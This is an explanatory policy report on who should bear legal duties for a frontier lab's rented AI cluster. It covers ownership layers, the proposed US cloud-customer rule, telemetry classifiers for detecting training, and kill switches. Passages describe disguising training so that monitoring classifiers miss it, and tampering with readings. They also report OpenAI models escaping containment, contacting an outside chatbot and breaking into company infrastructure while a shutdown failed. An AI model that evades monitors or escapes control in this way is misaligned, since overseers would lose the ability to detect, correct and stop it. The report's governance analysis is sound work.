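# Who should bear legal duties for an AI cluster that a neocloud hosts for one lab: the chip owner, the operator or the tenant?

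## Who owns, runs and uses a cluster that is rented to one AI lab?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, train and run those models on clusters. A cluster is thousands of specialised chips joined by fast network links so that they work almost as a single machine. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, and both rent much of the hardware they use. They rent some of it from hyperscalers, the handful of very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and some from neoclouds, whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. CoreWeave and Nscale are two of the better-known neoclouds.

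Governments have imposed or proposed legal duties for AI clusters. These may include checking who the customer is, applying for an export licence for the chips, securing the site, reporting incidents, and assessing the dangers of the model produced. The duty-holder is the person or company that a law makes responsible for such a task. When a lab runs its own chips in its own building, the lab is the only candidate. A rented cluster can have four or five candidates, because separate companies may own the building, own the chips and run the machines for a lab that has sole use of them.

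### What a neocloud is

*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) defines a neocloud as a cloud provider that concentrates on renting out GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. In 2024, most neocloud clusters had 2,048 chips or fewer. By the middle of 2026, the largest single contracts covered roughly 100,000 chips, according to *Neoclouds*, a survey by the AI data centre research firm Measured AI. Revenue at CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

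Neoclouds vary a good deal in what they own. Measured AI ranks six of them, from Crusoe, which builds power plants, down to Fluidstack, which has operated in leased buildings. Patel and Nishball also counted brokers and marketplaces as neoclouds, though these own no chips and only match chip owners with customers. A regulator who knows only that a company is a neocloud therefore knows what it sells but very little about what it owns.

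### The layers, from the ground up

The land under the data center may have a separate owner. In Denton, Texas, the city agreed to lease about 79 acres near a gas plant to Core Scientific, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton Texas data center*. Core Scientific is a former bitcoin miner, as is typical of the companies that build these data centers. Miners spent years acquiring cheap power, substations and grid connections, which AI companies now need and struggle to get. The neocloud usually takes a lease of 10 to 15 years from such a company. Some of these are triple-net leases, under which the neocloud pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent, and the landlord can have very little to do with running the site. Some neoclouds instead take a licence to use the space.

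The facility operator handles power, cooling and physical security. The operator may be the landlord, the neocloud or a contractor, and only the contract determines which. CoreWeave warns investors that it does not always control the equipment in its leased buildings, such as the generators and fuel tanks. Under one of its contracts, CoreWeave controls equipment that another company owns. An unnamed data-centre company builds and manages a site of up to 78 MW for CoreWeave, and has bought equipment for the site from CoreWeave that had originally cost CoreWeave $116 million. CoreWeave keeps the equipment on its own balance sheet because it still controls it under the agreement.

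The chip owner is the legal person that holds title to the chips, servers and network gear. It is often neither the landlord nor, strictly, the neocloud. The reasons involve lenders and are explained in a separate section below.

The cluster operator, usually the neocloud, installs the racks, loads the system software, monitors the servers, replaces those that fail, and keeps the network working. But the word "operator" is ambiguous, as CoreWeave's annual report shows. CoreWeave reports that it "operated 43 data centers" at the end of 2025, but in the risk section it says that, since it leases or licenses its sites, "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Both statements are accurate because CoreWeave operates clusters inside facilities that other companies operate.

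The tenant is the lab that uses the cluster. Its contract normally runs for years and is take-or-pay, so the lab pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave's committed contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. People in the trade often call such a contract a lease, and The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that CoreWeave planned to "lease the capacity" at Denton to OpenAI. In its accounts, CoreWeave classes its customer contracts as services, on the ground that it generally keeps the choice of which servers to use. This report calls the lab a tenant whether its contract is described as a lease or a service.

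### Why lenders want the chips in a separate company

AI servers cost more than the building around them and lose their value much sooner. Burch and Margulies (2026) write in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that lenders will fund a data centre over 15 years but discount GPUs heavily as collateral, because nobody knows what a five-year-old chip will fetch. They lend instead against the customer's promise to pay, so a neocloud usually needs a signed take-or-pay contract from a strong customer to borrow, even if it owns a large stock of chips.

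A neocloud usually puts the chips and the customer contract into a special-purpose company, which is created to hold particular assets and debts and usually has no staff. The neocloud manages the company. The lenders hold a pledge over its shares, so if the neocloud defaults, they can take over the company and go on collecting the customer's payments without seizing racks, contracts and bank accounts one at a time. The separation also makes it harder for the neocloud's other creditors to claim those assets.

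CoreWeave has built much of its fleet this way, using delayed-draw loans, which a borrower draws in stages as it buys equipment. It owed $9.7 billion on these loans at the end of 2025. In July of that year, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion delayed-draw loan to pay for hardware that would serve OpenAI. The loan was secured on substantially all the assets of a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC. The parties to CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) include three separate legal entities from the CoreWeave group: Co. VII as borrower, the holding company CCAC VII Holdco LLC as pledgor, and CoreWeave, Inc. as guarantor.

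CoreWeave guaranteed its earlier loans of this type without conditions, which tied the parent closely to the chip owner. The next subsidiary in the series, Co. VIII, borrowed up to $8.5 billion in March 2026 to buy servers for a customer contract. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the parent guarantees this debt only for specified "bad acts", which in such loans normally means things like fraud or misuse of the collateral. The company that owns the chips is now more financially separate from its parent, but it still depends on the parent's engineers for all work on them.

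The special-purpose company that owns the chips may also hold the customer contract, so the lab's supplier on paper can be a company with no employees. The chip owner's interest in the hardware also outlasts the lab's tenancy. For example, CoreWeave raised a later loan through another such company to pay for hardware dedicated to particular customer contracts. When those contracts end, the loan's terms let CoreWeave renew them or rent the capacity to other customers.

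### Shared, dedicated and bare metal

In a shared cloud, many customers use one pool of machines, often renting by the hour. Software called a hypervisor runs beneath the customers' own systems, divides each physical server into several virtual ones and keeps the customers separate. Someone who rents a virtual server generally doesn't know or care which physical machine it runs on. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent basic computing resources and run their own choice of software on them, developed around this model.

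Frontier labs instead want dedicated capacity, meaning thousands of connected chips reserved for years and delivered on a set date. The term covers a range of arrangements, because a contract can reserve a quantity of chips without specifying the particular machines. CoreWeave relies on this when it says that it keeps discretion over server selection. That discretion is real where a neocloud has many customers on one site and can move a customer from one row of racks to another, but it almost disappears when a single lab has taken every rack in the building, because there are no others to swap in.

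A separate question is how much of the provider's software runs between the customer and the hardware. A bare-metal customer gets whole physical servers without a hypervisor, and installs and controls its own software. Burch and Margulies found that by June 2026 bare metal was the most popular way to buy AI computing, mainly because AI companies would rather use their own software than pay extra for someone else's. Some services are only partly bare metal. CoreWeave's standard service has no hypervisor, but CoreWeave still manages the program that distributes jobs among the servers, and uses dedicated network processors to isolate its customers from each other.

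A rented machine can be dedicated or bare metal without being both. A researcher might rent one bare-metal server for an afternoon from a pool that hundreds of others use, and a bank might reserve machines for years but run them under the provider's hypervisor. A large lab's cluster is typically dedicated and, increasingly, also bare metal, so it differs from the shared pool about as much as a rented machine can.

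### Three real arrangements

OpenAI's cluster at Denton is the clearest example of a frontier lab renting directly from a neocloud. The city owns land there. Core Scientific is the builder and landlord, and *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) describes the site as "owned and operated by Core Scientific". CoreWeave rents the space, runs the cluster and supplies OpenAI. It had more than 16,000 GPUs working at the site by January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), and more than 50,000 by March, according to Measured AI. Co. VII probably owns the chips, since its loan was for hardware to serve OpenAI, but this is an inference because CoreWeave's announcement of the loan names no site. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion in shares, which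 would have made it the operator of both the facility and the cluster, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October.

Anthropic's planned cluster at River Bend, Louisiana, involves more parties, and it is less certain who will own the chips. Hut 8, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, is developing the site, Fluidstack is to operate the clusters, and Anthropic is to use them, with the first hall due in 2027 (Hut 8, 2025). Fluidstack has signed a 15-year triple-net lease worth $7.0 billion, and Google guarantees the rent. In a companion announcement, Hut 8 (2025) adds that it and Fluidstack expect to sign an agreement for "ongoing data center operations", with Google also guaranteeing those payments. This seems to mean that Hut 8 would run the building for a fee while Fluidstack runs what is inside it, so two companies would "operate" River Bend under two contracts.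 The word "tenant" is also ambiguous, since Louisiana Economic Development uses it for Fluidstack, not Anthropic, in its announcement *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*.

Hut 8 does not name the owner of the River Bend chips. Measured AI reports that they will be TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It also describes a special-purpose company that buys TPUs with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic for sites in four states, including Louisiana. If that company owns the River Bend chips, Anthropic would lease them from one firm and rely on a second to run them in a building owned by a third. Unlike at CoreWeave, the chip owner would not be a subsidiary of the neocloud, and the lab would have a contract with it directly.

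At the Abilene campus in Texas, the general cloud company Oracle does what CoreWeave does at Denton. Oracle took a 15-year lease, supplies and installs the chips, and uses them to serve OpenAI through its own cloud. Crusoe, a neocloud, is the developer. It built the campus but sold 92.3% of the joint venture behind it to the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2024.

| | Denton | River Bend | Abilene |
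|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Core Scientific owns and runs it | Hut 8 develops it; a separate agreement is to cover its running | Joint venture of Blue Owl (92.3%) and Crusoe (7.7%) |
| Chips | Probably CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII | Owner not announced; possibly a company that leases TPUs to Anthropic | Oracle supplies and installs them |
| Cluster operator | CoreWeave | Fluidstack | Oracle |
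| Lab with the use | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The number of layers also varies. Anthropic signed a 20-year deal worth roughly $19 billion with TeraWulf, the landlord of a campus in Kentucky, without a neocloud between them. Nscale's site in Ward County, Texas, has more layers. A landlord leases to an Nscale subsidiary, and Nscale supplies Microsoft, which uses such machines itself and also rents out computing to others.

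### The sample cluster

No two of these deals match, so it helps to apply each law to the same invented cluster. Company D owns a building and runs its power, cooling and security. Neocloud N leases the building from D. The chips belong to S, a special-purpose subsidiary of N that borrowed to buy them and has no staff. N runs the cluster and has a five-year take-or-pay contract with frontier lab T, which has sole use of the machines on bare metal. T's contract is with N rather than S to keep the roles distinct, though in practice the lenders might want T to contract with S. In a variant, large cloud company H rents the whole cluster from N and supplies it to T under its own name, with no change inside the building.

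The cluster has 50,000 chips comparable to those in Nvidia's GB200, a board with two AI processors, each of which counts here as one chip. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster performs about 1.25 × 10²⁰. These figures are for "dense" arithmetic; the advertised speed is twice as high because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The TPP is therefore about 40,000 per chip (2,500 × 16) and 2 billion for the cluster.

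Seventy-two chips share a rack that draws about 130 kilowatts, so the 50,000 chips fill some 700 racks with an IT load of roughly 90 MW. A real site would set aside more power. Denton had about 130 MW for its first 50,000 or so chips. The research group Epoch AI puts that campus at 262 MW for the equivalent of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which is nearly the same power per unit of computing. Storage, other servers and spare capacity probably account for most of the extra power. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene can take up to 50,000 GB200s, so the sample cluster would fill one building.

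Several frontier AI laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. No cluster reaches its theoretical speed in practice. If this one runs at 40% of that speed, a training run of that size takes 10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. T could complete a dozen or more such runs a year on machines that it neither owns nor maintains.

A legal duty on the "owner" of AI infrastructure falls on S if infrastructure means the chips and on D if it means the building. A duty on the "operator" could bind D, which keeps the power on, or N, which keeps the servers running. N is the obvious "provider", but if H is involved, H is the only provider T has dealt with, and D also provides data-centre services to N. "Customer" is ambiguous too, because N is D's customer and T is N's. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts separates some of these roles in *Data Centers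 in Texas*, its register for a data-centre tax exemption, which has columns for owner, occupant and operator. Some sites have one company in all three. Another has CoreWeave as an occupant, with Core Scientific in the same row, and a lab that rents from CoreWeave need not appear anywhere. Most statutes distinguish fewer roles than this register does. A law that uses a single word for the duty-holder, without specifying the layer, could bind D, S, N or H and miss T, the only company that decides what the chips compute.

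## What can each party see on the cluster, and what can it stop?

A legal duty achieves little if its holder has no means of performing it. A law could order D, which runs the building around the sample cluster, to report every large training run, but D has no record of when one starts. Governments and researchers have proposed seven main duties for AI computing:

- identify the user, which is the core of a know-your-customer (KYC) duty;
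- report large training runs;
- protect the hardware and the model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model;
- keep records of who used the machines, when and how much;
- stop a workload when an authority orders it;
- account for where the chips are;
- assess the risks of the model that the chips train or run.

Several of these appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used the order as its test case for what cloud companies could do. The order required labs to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and it required companies that owned or were developing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' locations. The sample cluster exceeds that second threshold by a quarter.

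Lawmakers have recently taken more interest in the duty to stop a workload. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, contained a shutdown duty, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes efforts in Washington to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Some of the pressure for risk assessment comes from OpenAI, whose *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for mandatory safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback).

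### What each party sees

D's meters show how much power each hall draws, and its guards and cameras record who goes in and what comes out. D can infer from a steady 90 MW draw that the cluster is busy, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering questions from T's customers. D can lock doors or cut the power by opening a breaker, and it is the party most likely to notice a lorry taking racks away.

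N sees much more, though how much depends on who runs the software. Every cluster operator collects telemetry (automatic readings of temperature, power, network traffic and the like) to find failing machines. An operator that also runs the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, knows when each job started and how many chips it took. CoreWeave runs the scheduler in its standard service. If T brings its own scheduler, N loses the job list and has to infer from network traffic which servers are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues note that the provider controls the network even on bare metal.

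S has no staff, so it gets its information through N. It should have a list of the chips it bought, a record of payments and whatever reports its lenders demand. The list could help a regulator trace chips by serial number, but somebody from N or D would have to inspect the racks in person to check that the chips are still there.

The tenant has the code, the training data, the weights and the results of its own safety tests. But it sees little of the building, and it can't easily check whom the neocloud lets into the data hall or where failed servers go for repair.

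| Party | Sees | Usually cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, facility operator | Power draw, heat, people and goods going in and out | Which jobs are running | Power and entry, for a hall or the whole site |
| N, cluster operator | Network traffic, server health, and the job list if it runs the scheduler | Code, data and weights on bare metal | Network links, servers, T's access |
| S, chip owner | Payments, a list of chips, reports from N | Anything that happens on the chips | Nothing directly; it can enforce its contracts |
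| T, tenant | Code, data, weights, test results, its own users | Building security, physical handling of the chips | One job, one model or all its work |

Only the tenant has what it needs to assess a model's risks. The duties to identify, report, record and stop are harder to assign, because the neocloud has some of the necessary information and controls.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as go-betweens, much as they use banks to check customers and report suspicious payments. They proposed four roles for providers and assessed how far providers could perform each with existing technology.

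As a securer, the provider protects the site, the network and the firmware (the basic software built into the hardware), while the customer protects its own accounts and data. Heim and colleagues thought that if both were careful, they could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. As a record keeper, the provider stores data on customers and their usage, as providers largely do already to send bills and fix faults.

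As a verifier, the provider takes a more active role, checking what the customer has told it or the government. Identity checks and workload classification (telling training from other kinds of work) were "likely feasible" for large customers, and estimating how much computing the customer used was feasible. Checking details, such as which data went into a model or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, was impossible without seeing the customer's code or data.

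As an enforcer, the provider restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues rated doing this to a whole account as highly feasible and said that providers already do it. They did not think a provider could yet single out one dangerous model, because it would have to look inside the customer's work.

Their case leans on a provider with many customers. Such a provider gives the regulator one place to check several AI firms, and it can pick out the few customers that use enough computing to matter. N has one customer on the sample cluster, and everyone involved already knows that it is a frontier lab. Identifying T takes no effort, because T signed a five-year contract and N's lenders will have studied its credit before they lent. (If H rents the cluster and supplies it to T, N's customer is H, and the identity check means something again.)

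Record keeping also reveals less than it would in a shared cloud. Heim and colleagues point to bills as a record of how long each customer used which machines, which a customer can hardly falsify. But T's take-or-pay bill would look much the same if the chips sat idle, so N's records would show use only if it also kept telemetry.

N keeps almost all of the securer's role. It no longer has to keep rival customers apart on this cluster, but it still has to guard the building and patch the firmware, because T can't do either from its own offices. It is unclear whether N can verify what T runs, and how precisely N can stop it.

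### Estimating how much computing a lab has used

Heim and colleagues describe two ways of measuring how much compute a customer uses, which they call compute accounting. The simpler one multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time the customer had them and by an assumed rate of use. The sample cluster performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, by the same arithmetic that gave 23 days for a run of 10²⁶.

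The other way uses measurements from the machines. Counters on a chip record how many instructions it has executed, and other readings show how much data moves through its memory or between chips. A provider without access to the software on a server can still measure its power consumption and network traffic. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

Both methods give an upper limit on the size of any single job. A month on the sample cluster could go to one training run above 10²⁶ operations, to ten smaller runs, or entirely to serving customers. In a shared cloud, the limit is a useful filter because very few customers come near the threshold. But T could cross the threshold every month of its contract, so the estimate would flag T permanently without showing whether T had actually crossed it.

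To divide the total into jobs, N needs to know which servers worked together. The source, destination and timing of traffic between servers can reveal this, and N controls the network even on bare metal. N therefore has a reasonable chance of noticing that 40,000 chips ran one task for three weeks, but it would still need some way to tell what the task was.

Heim and colleagues accept firm limits on how closely a provider should inspect what its customers do. They note that providers do not look at customers' data without permission unless the cluster's health or the law requires it, and they reject a scheme that would give providers direct access to code and data. They also warn that detailed usage readings can reveal something about a customer's data.

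They hope to get round this with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify facts about a computation without revealing the rest of it. T could use one to prove to N that it had run a given safety test, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 chips have the feature, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in a working data centre. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, still rates certificates that a model ran inside one as only "near-term". It rates hardware-backed certificates for each output as further off, because they need research and development.

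### Telling training from other work

Workload classification avoids the confidentiality problem if it can rely on readings that contain no code or data. The results available to Heim and colleagues were promising. Classifiers had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using recordings of more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

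Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a much harder test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, a close relative of the chips in the sample cluster. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (the use of a finished model) and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a vote among 400 decision trees, was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

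Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. The classifier averaged 95.2% against types of disguise that were new to it, but this fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a lasting advantage, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and so uses more energy. A lab can't eliminate this difference, though it can spread the energy use out or do less training.

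These results are strong, but they don't transfer directly to the sample cluster. The largest tests used eight chips in one server, whereas T has 50,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari classified 30-second stretches, and doing this continuously on a chip running only inference would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator could pool the verdicts over many chips and hours to remove random errors, but pooling would not help if an inference job resembled training on every chip it used.

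Bare metal creates a more basic problem, because the results hold only if nobody has tampered with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them, from a hardware operator, who controls all the software and could send a regulator false readings. They conclude that monitoring a hardware operator would require tamper-resistant chips and signed readings. T is legally a tenant, but on bare metal it installs the operating system, which gives it much of the hardware operator's power over the readings. N would need T's agreement to run monitoring software on the servers, and some assurance that T had not tampered with it.

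Measuring from outside the server would avoid this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits round a cable. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. D's ordinary power meters could not do this, because they are far slower and add up the consumption of many chips. Somebody would have to fit probes inside N's racks, probably because a regulator insisted, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across a large cluster.

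Asking whether a cluster is training a model may also become less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as models do more computing in use and as later adjustments to trained models become more powerful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) already rejects one supposed sign of training, more precise arithmetic, because developers have trained large models at low precision.

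A lab like T trains models all year, so a regulator would learn little from being told that a workload is training. It would want to know how large each run was and whether T had reported it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations from customers and compare them with the telemetry, which seems the most workable form of verification for a single tenant. If T declares a two-week run on 10,000 chips and N's network records show 40,000 chips working together for six weeks, N has grounds to question T without reading its code. N could not confirm what the model was or whether T had tested it properly.

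### Ways to stop a run

The lab has the most precise means of stopping work on the cluster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model generates output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh on each request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working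 again.

A stop of this kind leaves other jobs running and saved work intact. But it acts on a model's output, and a model need not generate any during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of existing text. An order to halt a pre-training run would therefore seem to require another method, such as cancelling the job in the scheduler.

The 35 seconds also start only once a person or program decides to act. On September 20, 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a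 half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second switch would have ended the incident in less than 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem.

A lab's own switch works only while the lab is willing to use it and still controls its systems, and neither is certain. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got past its restrictions during a cybersecurity test and broke into part of the company's own research infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). N has several switches outside the lab's software, which would be a useful backup in such a case.

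N could cut the link between the cluster and the internet. This would stop the model from reaching outside systems, but the chips would keep computing, and T's engineers might lose their connection to the job. N could instead cut the links between servers. A large training run would soon stall, because its chips must constantly exchange results, but each server could still run a smaller model on its own. N could also switch the servers off. If T saves its progress once an hour, a sudden shutdown would destroy up to 50,000 chip-hours of work, and any customers T serves from the cluster would lose service. Heim and colleagues also mention milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access or reducing its share of the machines. On bare metal, N would struggle to apply any of these measures to a single job without T's help.

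D can stop every job at once by cutting the power. Batteries and generators keep the servers running when the grid fails, so D would have to cut the supply between them and the racks, and in some buildings D shares control of that equipment with its tenant. Cutting the power also erases whatever the servers hold in working memory, which may include evidence of what went wrong, and instantly removes a load of some 90 MW from the grid. S could only terminate a contract or go to court, which is far too slow for an emergency.

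Shutting down one site is more likely to stop training than inference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as very hard to move, because its chips must stay closely synchronised, and inference as easier, because an operator can run copies of a model in several places. If N or D shut down the sample cluster in the middle of a training run, T would need another cluster of similar size to continue. A finished model might already be running in a dozen other data centres, and N and D would have no way to find out which ones.

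## Does a cluster reserved for one customer count as a cloud service in US law?

N can identify its customer, keep records and switch off servers, but a law can require it to do these things only if the law's definition of who must comply covers N. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to identify customers and report some training runs. The rule has never taken effect, but its definitions are a good test of whether a 50,000-chip cluster with one customer is a cloud service. Such a cluster barely meets the usual technical definition of cloud computing.

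### The technical definition

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five essential characteristics of cloud computing. Customers can obtain computing resources without dealing with the provider's staff, and they reach those resources over a network. The provider pools its machines among many customers and reassigns them as demand shifts. Customers can scale up and down rapidly, and the supply often seems unlimited to them. The system also meters what they use.

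The sample cluster has the network access, and N could meter usage with its telemetry, but the other three characteristics are missing. T got its chips by negotiating a five-year contract. N serves nobody else from the cluster, so the chips are not pooled, and T knows exactly which building they are in, which a cloud customer generally does not. T also cannot add 10,000 chips next week or stop paying for 10,000 it no longer needs.

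Mell and Grance, however, allow for exclusive use. Their "private cloud" serves a single organisation with several internal consumers, such as business units, and an outside company may own and run it at another site. T's research teams share the 50,000 chips, and T's scheduler moves capacity between the teams, so from inside T the cluster looks much like a private cloud.

However, T supplies much of what makes the cluster a cloud service. Mell and Grance divide cloud infrastructure into a physical layer, the hardware, and an abstraction layer, the software that produces the five characteristics. On a bare-metal cluster, N supplies the hardware and T installs most of the software. N is then closer to a supplier of cloud hardware, and T turns that hardware into a cloud for its own staff.

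NIST wrote the definition as guidance for federal agencies, so it doesn't directly create any legal duties. But if a law adopted the definition unchanged, N could reasonably argue that it is not a cloud provider.

### The definition of an IaaS product, phrase by phrase

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. His stated concern was that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to other servers before investigators can trace them. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers.

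Commerce took three years to propose a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The proposed rule kept the order's definition of an IaaS product, which closely follows Mell and Grance's description of IaaS but leaves out their five characteristics of cloud computing. A product can therefore qualify without pooled resources, rapid scaling or self-service.

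The definition begins with a product or service "offered to a consumer", including free trials. N's possible argument that it never made such an offer, because it negotiated privately with one buyer, seems weak. Neither the order nor the proposal requires an offer to the public or a minimum number of customers. Commerce proposed to count anyone who contracts with a provider for an account as a customer, and an "account" is just a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS, with records of the transactions.

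The product must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". The order uses "or" where Mell and Grance used "and", so providing any one of these is enough. A cluster of 50,000 AI chips clearly provides processing.

The consumer must also be able to run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications. This excludes finished products such as an online payroll service, whose customers use only the supplier's program. A bare-metal cluster meets this condition more fully than a virtual server does, because T installs everything from the operating system up. T is normally not an IaaS provider to its own users under this condition, because someone who queries T's model is using T's software. This is less clear when T's model writes a program for a user and runs it on T's servers.

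Under the next phrase, which matters most for neocloud contracts, the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware" but does control the operating systems, storage and applications. T fits this description because it decides what every chip computes, while N installs, repairs and replaces the machines. A lab that leased chips and ran them with its own engineers might not fit. Trump's order describes IaaS as the use of rented or leased servers without responsibility for their maintenance and operating costs. Commerce likewise wrote of customers who contract with a third party for access to hardware that they do not manage.

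Anthropic's planned cluster at River Bend could fall in between. If Anthropic leases the chips from one company and relies on Fluidstack to run them, neither company both supplies and runs the hardware. Commerce did not discuss such a split. But calling the contract a lease clearly would not avoid the rule, because the order tells Commerce to set procedures for identifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee".

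The definition then explicitly includes four kinds of service. In a "managed" service, the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. In an "unmanaged" one, the provider is responsible only for keeping the product available. CoreWeave's standard service is managed, because CoreWeave runs the scheduler. N's service to T is closer to unmanaged, though N still patches the firmware. The rule would treat the two companies' services alike.

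"Virtualized" services are rentals of virtual servers. "Dedicated" services provide the total computing resources of a physical machine "to a single person", and the order gives bare-metal servers as an example. So T's sole use of the machines does not exclude N's service from the definition. If one whole server is an IaaS product, thousands of them under one contract are too, since the definition has no upper limit on size. If a lab reserved machines for years but ran them under N's hypervisor, the definition would still cover the service as virtualized.

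Commerce nevertheless seems to have had in mind providers that open many more accounts. Its cost estimates assume that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts subject to the rule each year. N opened one account for the sample cluster and might not open another there for five years.

### The chip owner and the landlord

Under Commerce's proposal, ownership can make a product American, but it doesn't determine who has the duties. A *US IaaS product* is one that a US person owns or that someone operates in the United States. A *US IaaS provider* is a US person that "offers" an IaaS product. US persons include companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country.

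S owns the chips but offers nothing to T, so it is probably not a provider. N installs and runs the hardware itself, which a typical consumer under the definition would not do. This weakens the argument that S offers IaaS to N, which then resells it.

The answer changes if S signs the contract with T, as lenders sometimes prefer. S would then be the company offering the service, and the duties would fall on it even though it has no staff. On a certification form that Commerce proposed, S would have to report that zero employees work on providing IaaS. N would do the work for S under their management agreement, but S would be legally responsible, or at best both would be.

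D supplies space, power and cooling, none of which is a computing resource in the ordinary sense. Commerce used similar reasoning to exclude domain name registrars, which it said provide no processing, storage, network or other fundamental computing resource. Commerce also gave an example in which Corporation A trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in a building that Corporation C owns. Corporation A must report the training, but the example assigns no duty to Corporation C. A landlord that also sold network connections would provide one of the listed resources, but its customers still could not run their own software on those connections.

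Because the proposed duties depend on who makes the offer, they leave a gap abroad. Commerce proposed that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider would not itself count as a US provider. If N moved the sample cluster to Norway and rented it out through a Norwegian subsidiary, the chips could still be a US IaaS product because S owns them, but no party would clearly have the duties. A foreign branch of N would be covered because it is legally part of the US company.

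### What the provider would have had to do

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. It would have to check whether each customer was a US person. For a foreign customer, it would collect the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify the program to Commerce every year. Commerce could also order providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons or countries, and violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

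The provider would have to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own or control at least 25% of the customer or who exercise "substantial control" over it. Commerce asked for comments on the term "substantial control".

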